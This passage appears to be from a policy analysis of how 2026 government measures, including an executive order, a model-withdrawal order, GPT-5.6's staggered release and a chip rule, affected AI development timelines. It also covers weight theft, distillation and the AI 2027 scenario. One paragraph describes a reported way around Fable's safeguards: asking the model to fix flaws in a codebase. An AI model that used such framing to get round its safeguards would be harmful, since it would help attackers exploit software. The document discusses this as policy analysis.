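Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

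The order speeds up access for the government and selected defenders and may delay public release, but it does not limit training. Fudan University notes that earlier drafts of the order included longer and stricter reviews, and that some of Trump's advisers wanted to protect the pace of new releases.

The order could give defenders with early access more time to make decisions, but it gives no extra time to those outside the programme, such as a hospital without early access. AISI's measurements suggest that an open-weight model matches the leading model four to seven months after the leading model's release. If so, a month of early access would give defenders in the programme five to eight months to repair their systems before anyone can download a similar model.

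The order could leave America's rivals less time to make decisions. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw it finds during its month of early access could help with either job. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) openly recommends a period of exclusive military access to new models.

It is hard to judge how the process works in practice. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

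### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

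Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but a request to repair code does show how hard it is to block attackers without also blocking defenders.

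The order slowed the use of AI for about two and a half weeks. It may also have slowed development at Anthropic, because foreign researchers there lost access to the company's best models. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model for a different reason, but its switch shows that American restrictions can push users toward Chinese models.

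### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). By then, the company had been showing the model to officials for a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration reasoned a staggered release would let American intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments could use the model.

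The public release was set for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), so the limited preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI agreed to the preview but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from defenders. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information.

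The request delayed customers but did not delay training. Concern about hacking did lead OpenAI to use the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for ways around its safeguards. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could do that in about three days, so the searches probably diverted little computing power from other work.

### The chip rule of November

American export rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule was meant to prevent this.

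Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If several data centres work as one, their computing power is added together.

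Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there will be diverted.

This measure could slow AI development itself, but mainly for Chinese companies. It may also redirect chips to other customers. But it is weak evidence about cyber-weapons, because the United States has been tightening chip controls since 2022, long before Mythos Preview.

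The rule also removed an export category for model weights, created in January 2025, that the Trump administration had never enforced. The government can still restrict particular models in other ways, as it did in June.

### Whether fear made the United States speed up

None of the four measures made American companies train more capable models sooner:

| Measure | Whom it helps | Whom it delays | Effect on developing new models |
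|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies and chosen defenders, who get early access | The public, if developers take part | No direct effect |
| Export-control order | Possibly Anthropic's competitors | All users of two models | Possibly slower at Anthropic for about two and a half weeks |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Agencies and about 20 companies | Other customers, by 13 days | Little or none |
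| Chip rule | Possibly other buyers of chips | Chinese companies and the data centres that serve them | Slower in China, if companies cannot replace the chips |

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that fear works mainly by discouraging regulation. At the start of his second term, Trump argued that too many rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China. In September 2026 he gathered AI leaders at the White House to announce an accord on superintelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

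The timing makes cyber-weapons an unlikely reason for light AI regulation. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI rules in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview, and his administration intervened more after the model's hacking ability became known. Competition with China may well have kept regulation light, but fear of cyber-weapons seems to have led to more intervention.

Trump's June memorandum told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which may give other countries less time to make decisions. It could also affect AI development if agencies become large enough customers to change what companies build. The Pentagon's request for tens of billions of dollars for AI would be better evidence for the fourth premise if Congress approves it and companies use the money to train stronger models.

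The premise might also be true of China. Fudan University's prediction that other countries will try to catch up is reasonable, but evidence of what the Chinese government has decided would be more useful.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, partly because of security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

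*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement of the pause. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

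Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that its model's median estimate is a delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so much of what its staff learn will still be useful when pretraining starts.

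Both could be right. Anthropic may lose customers over a six-week delay if a competitor releases a better model first, but the delay may barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to do research on more capable ones. Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the delay is shorter than it sounds. In a simplified version, if the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs:

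*w × (1 − 1/r)*

A 14-day wait sets research back by a little over two days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. The setback grows if the company waits with every new model, since each delay also holds back later models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model. The two sets of estimates, which assume that the waits continue as AI speeds up its own development, are:

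| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates come from versions of the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they suggest that repeated waits slow development much more than one late training run does.

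### Theft and imitation

Cyber-weapons can shorten a development timeline more directly, as Anthropic's concern about its weights suggests. A rival that breaks into an AI company and copies the weights gets a finished model without training it.

Suppose a follower is nine months behind and steals the leader's current model. It catches up at once, as long as it has enough chips to run the model. If it then improves the model at two-thirds of the leader's speed, it will be four months behind after a year. The theft shortens the follower's timeline without making the best model in the world any better.

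A follower can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The weaker model learns to respond similarly, and its developer needs far less data and computing power. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

Elbaum gives the example of a 2023 Stanford project that produced a model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started with Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, and the $600 doesn't include the cost of developing either one.

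Elbaum also calls distillation a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. That may be right, but Chinese companies also have skilled researchers and their own methods, and the narrower gap does not show how much of their progress came from copying.

Competitors cannot distill a model until they have access to it. Restricting a new model to trusted partners therefore delays them as well as ordinary customers, though a delay as short as GPT-5.6's 13 days makes little difference. Thieves can steal a model's weights before any release, so theft is the greater danger to a company that keeps its best models private.

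Trump's June memorandum told agencies to work with companies against both threats. According to Fudan University, the proposed help includes sharing intelligence about attackers, vetting staff and strengthening data-centre security. If AI makes break-ins easier, companies may have to spend more time on protection before they train or release a model. Theft could then delay the leading developers as well as helping others advance faster.

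### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, hacking ability helps draw governments into AI development. A leading American company, OpenBrain, trains a model to program and browse the web, and the same training makes it good at hacking. In early 2027 OpenBrain shows a stronger model to the government. Officials are most interested in using it for cyberwarfare, because thousands of copies could search for security flaws at the same time. China then steals that model's weights, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company.

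ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) notes that the scenario is a plausible warning and not a claim about what must happen. Some of it had nevertheless happened by December 2026:

| In the scenario | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training in programming also produces a good hacker | Anthropic said this of Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Officials take a strong interest in AI for cyberwarfare in early 2027 | Officials were calling Mythos a cyber-weapon by June 2026 |
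| China steals the weights of a leading American model in February 2027 | The White House had accused China of distillation, which copies a model's behaviour but not its weights |
| The United States retaliates with cyberattacks | The United States had tightened chip controls and had not announced any such attack |
| China begins to bring its AI companies together under state control in mid-2026 | Moonshot AI was still publishing its own open-weight models in November 2026 |

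The scenario was right about the first two premises and nearly right about the third. It set the theft and the retaliation in 2027, so they could still happen on schedule. But it did not include the American government ordering a leading company to withdraw its newest models, or the company later postponing a training run to improve security.

The scenario may itself have influenced events. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nobody knows whether it made officials more eager to race or more cautious. Members of the AI Futures Project now want governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

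### Whether companies would have moved as fast anyway

Companies would have had strong reasons to build these models even if no government had feared a cyberattack. Programmers pay for AI that writes code, and GPT-5.6 came in three versions at different prices for different kinds of customer. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September before the delay was announced, that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom".

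The events of June 2026 support the view that commerce sets the pace of AI development. Anthropic wanted to keep its models available and OpenAI wanted a wide release, while the government wanted both to wait. If fear of cyber-weapons had been the main force behind AI development, officials would more likely have urged the companies to move faster.

Commerce and national rivalry can still reinforce each other. In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

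In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Without foreign rivals, he would have one less reason to reject a pause, and lawmakers might find it easier to impose a limit. Rivalry could therefore shorten the development timeline by preventing delays, even if it adds little money or talent. However, this worry is about AI as a whole, and cyber-weapons are only part of it.

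Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what to do. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both men favour talks with China, and in his essay Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.
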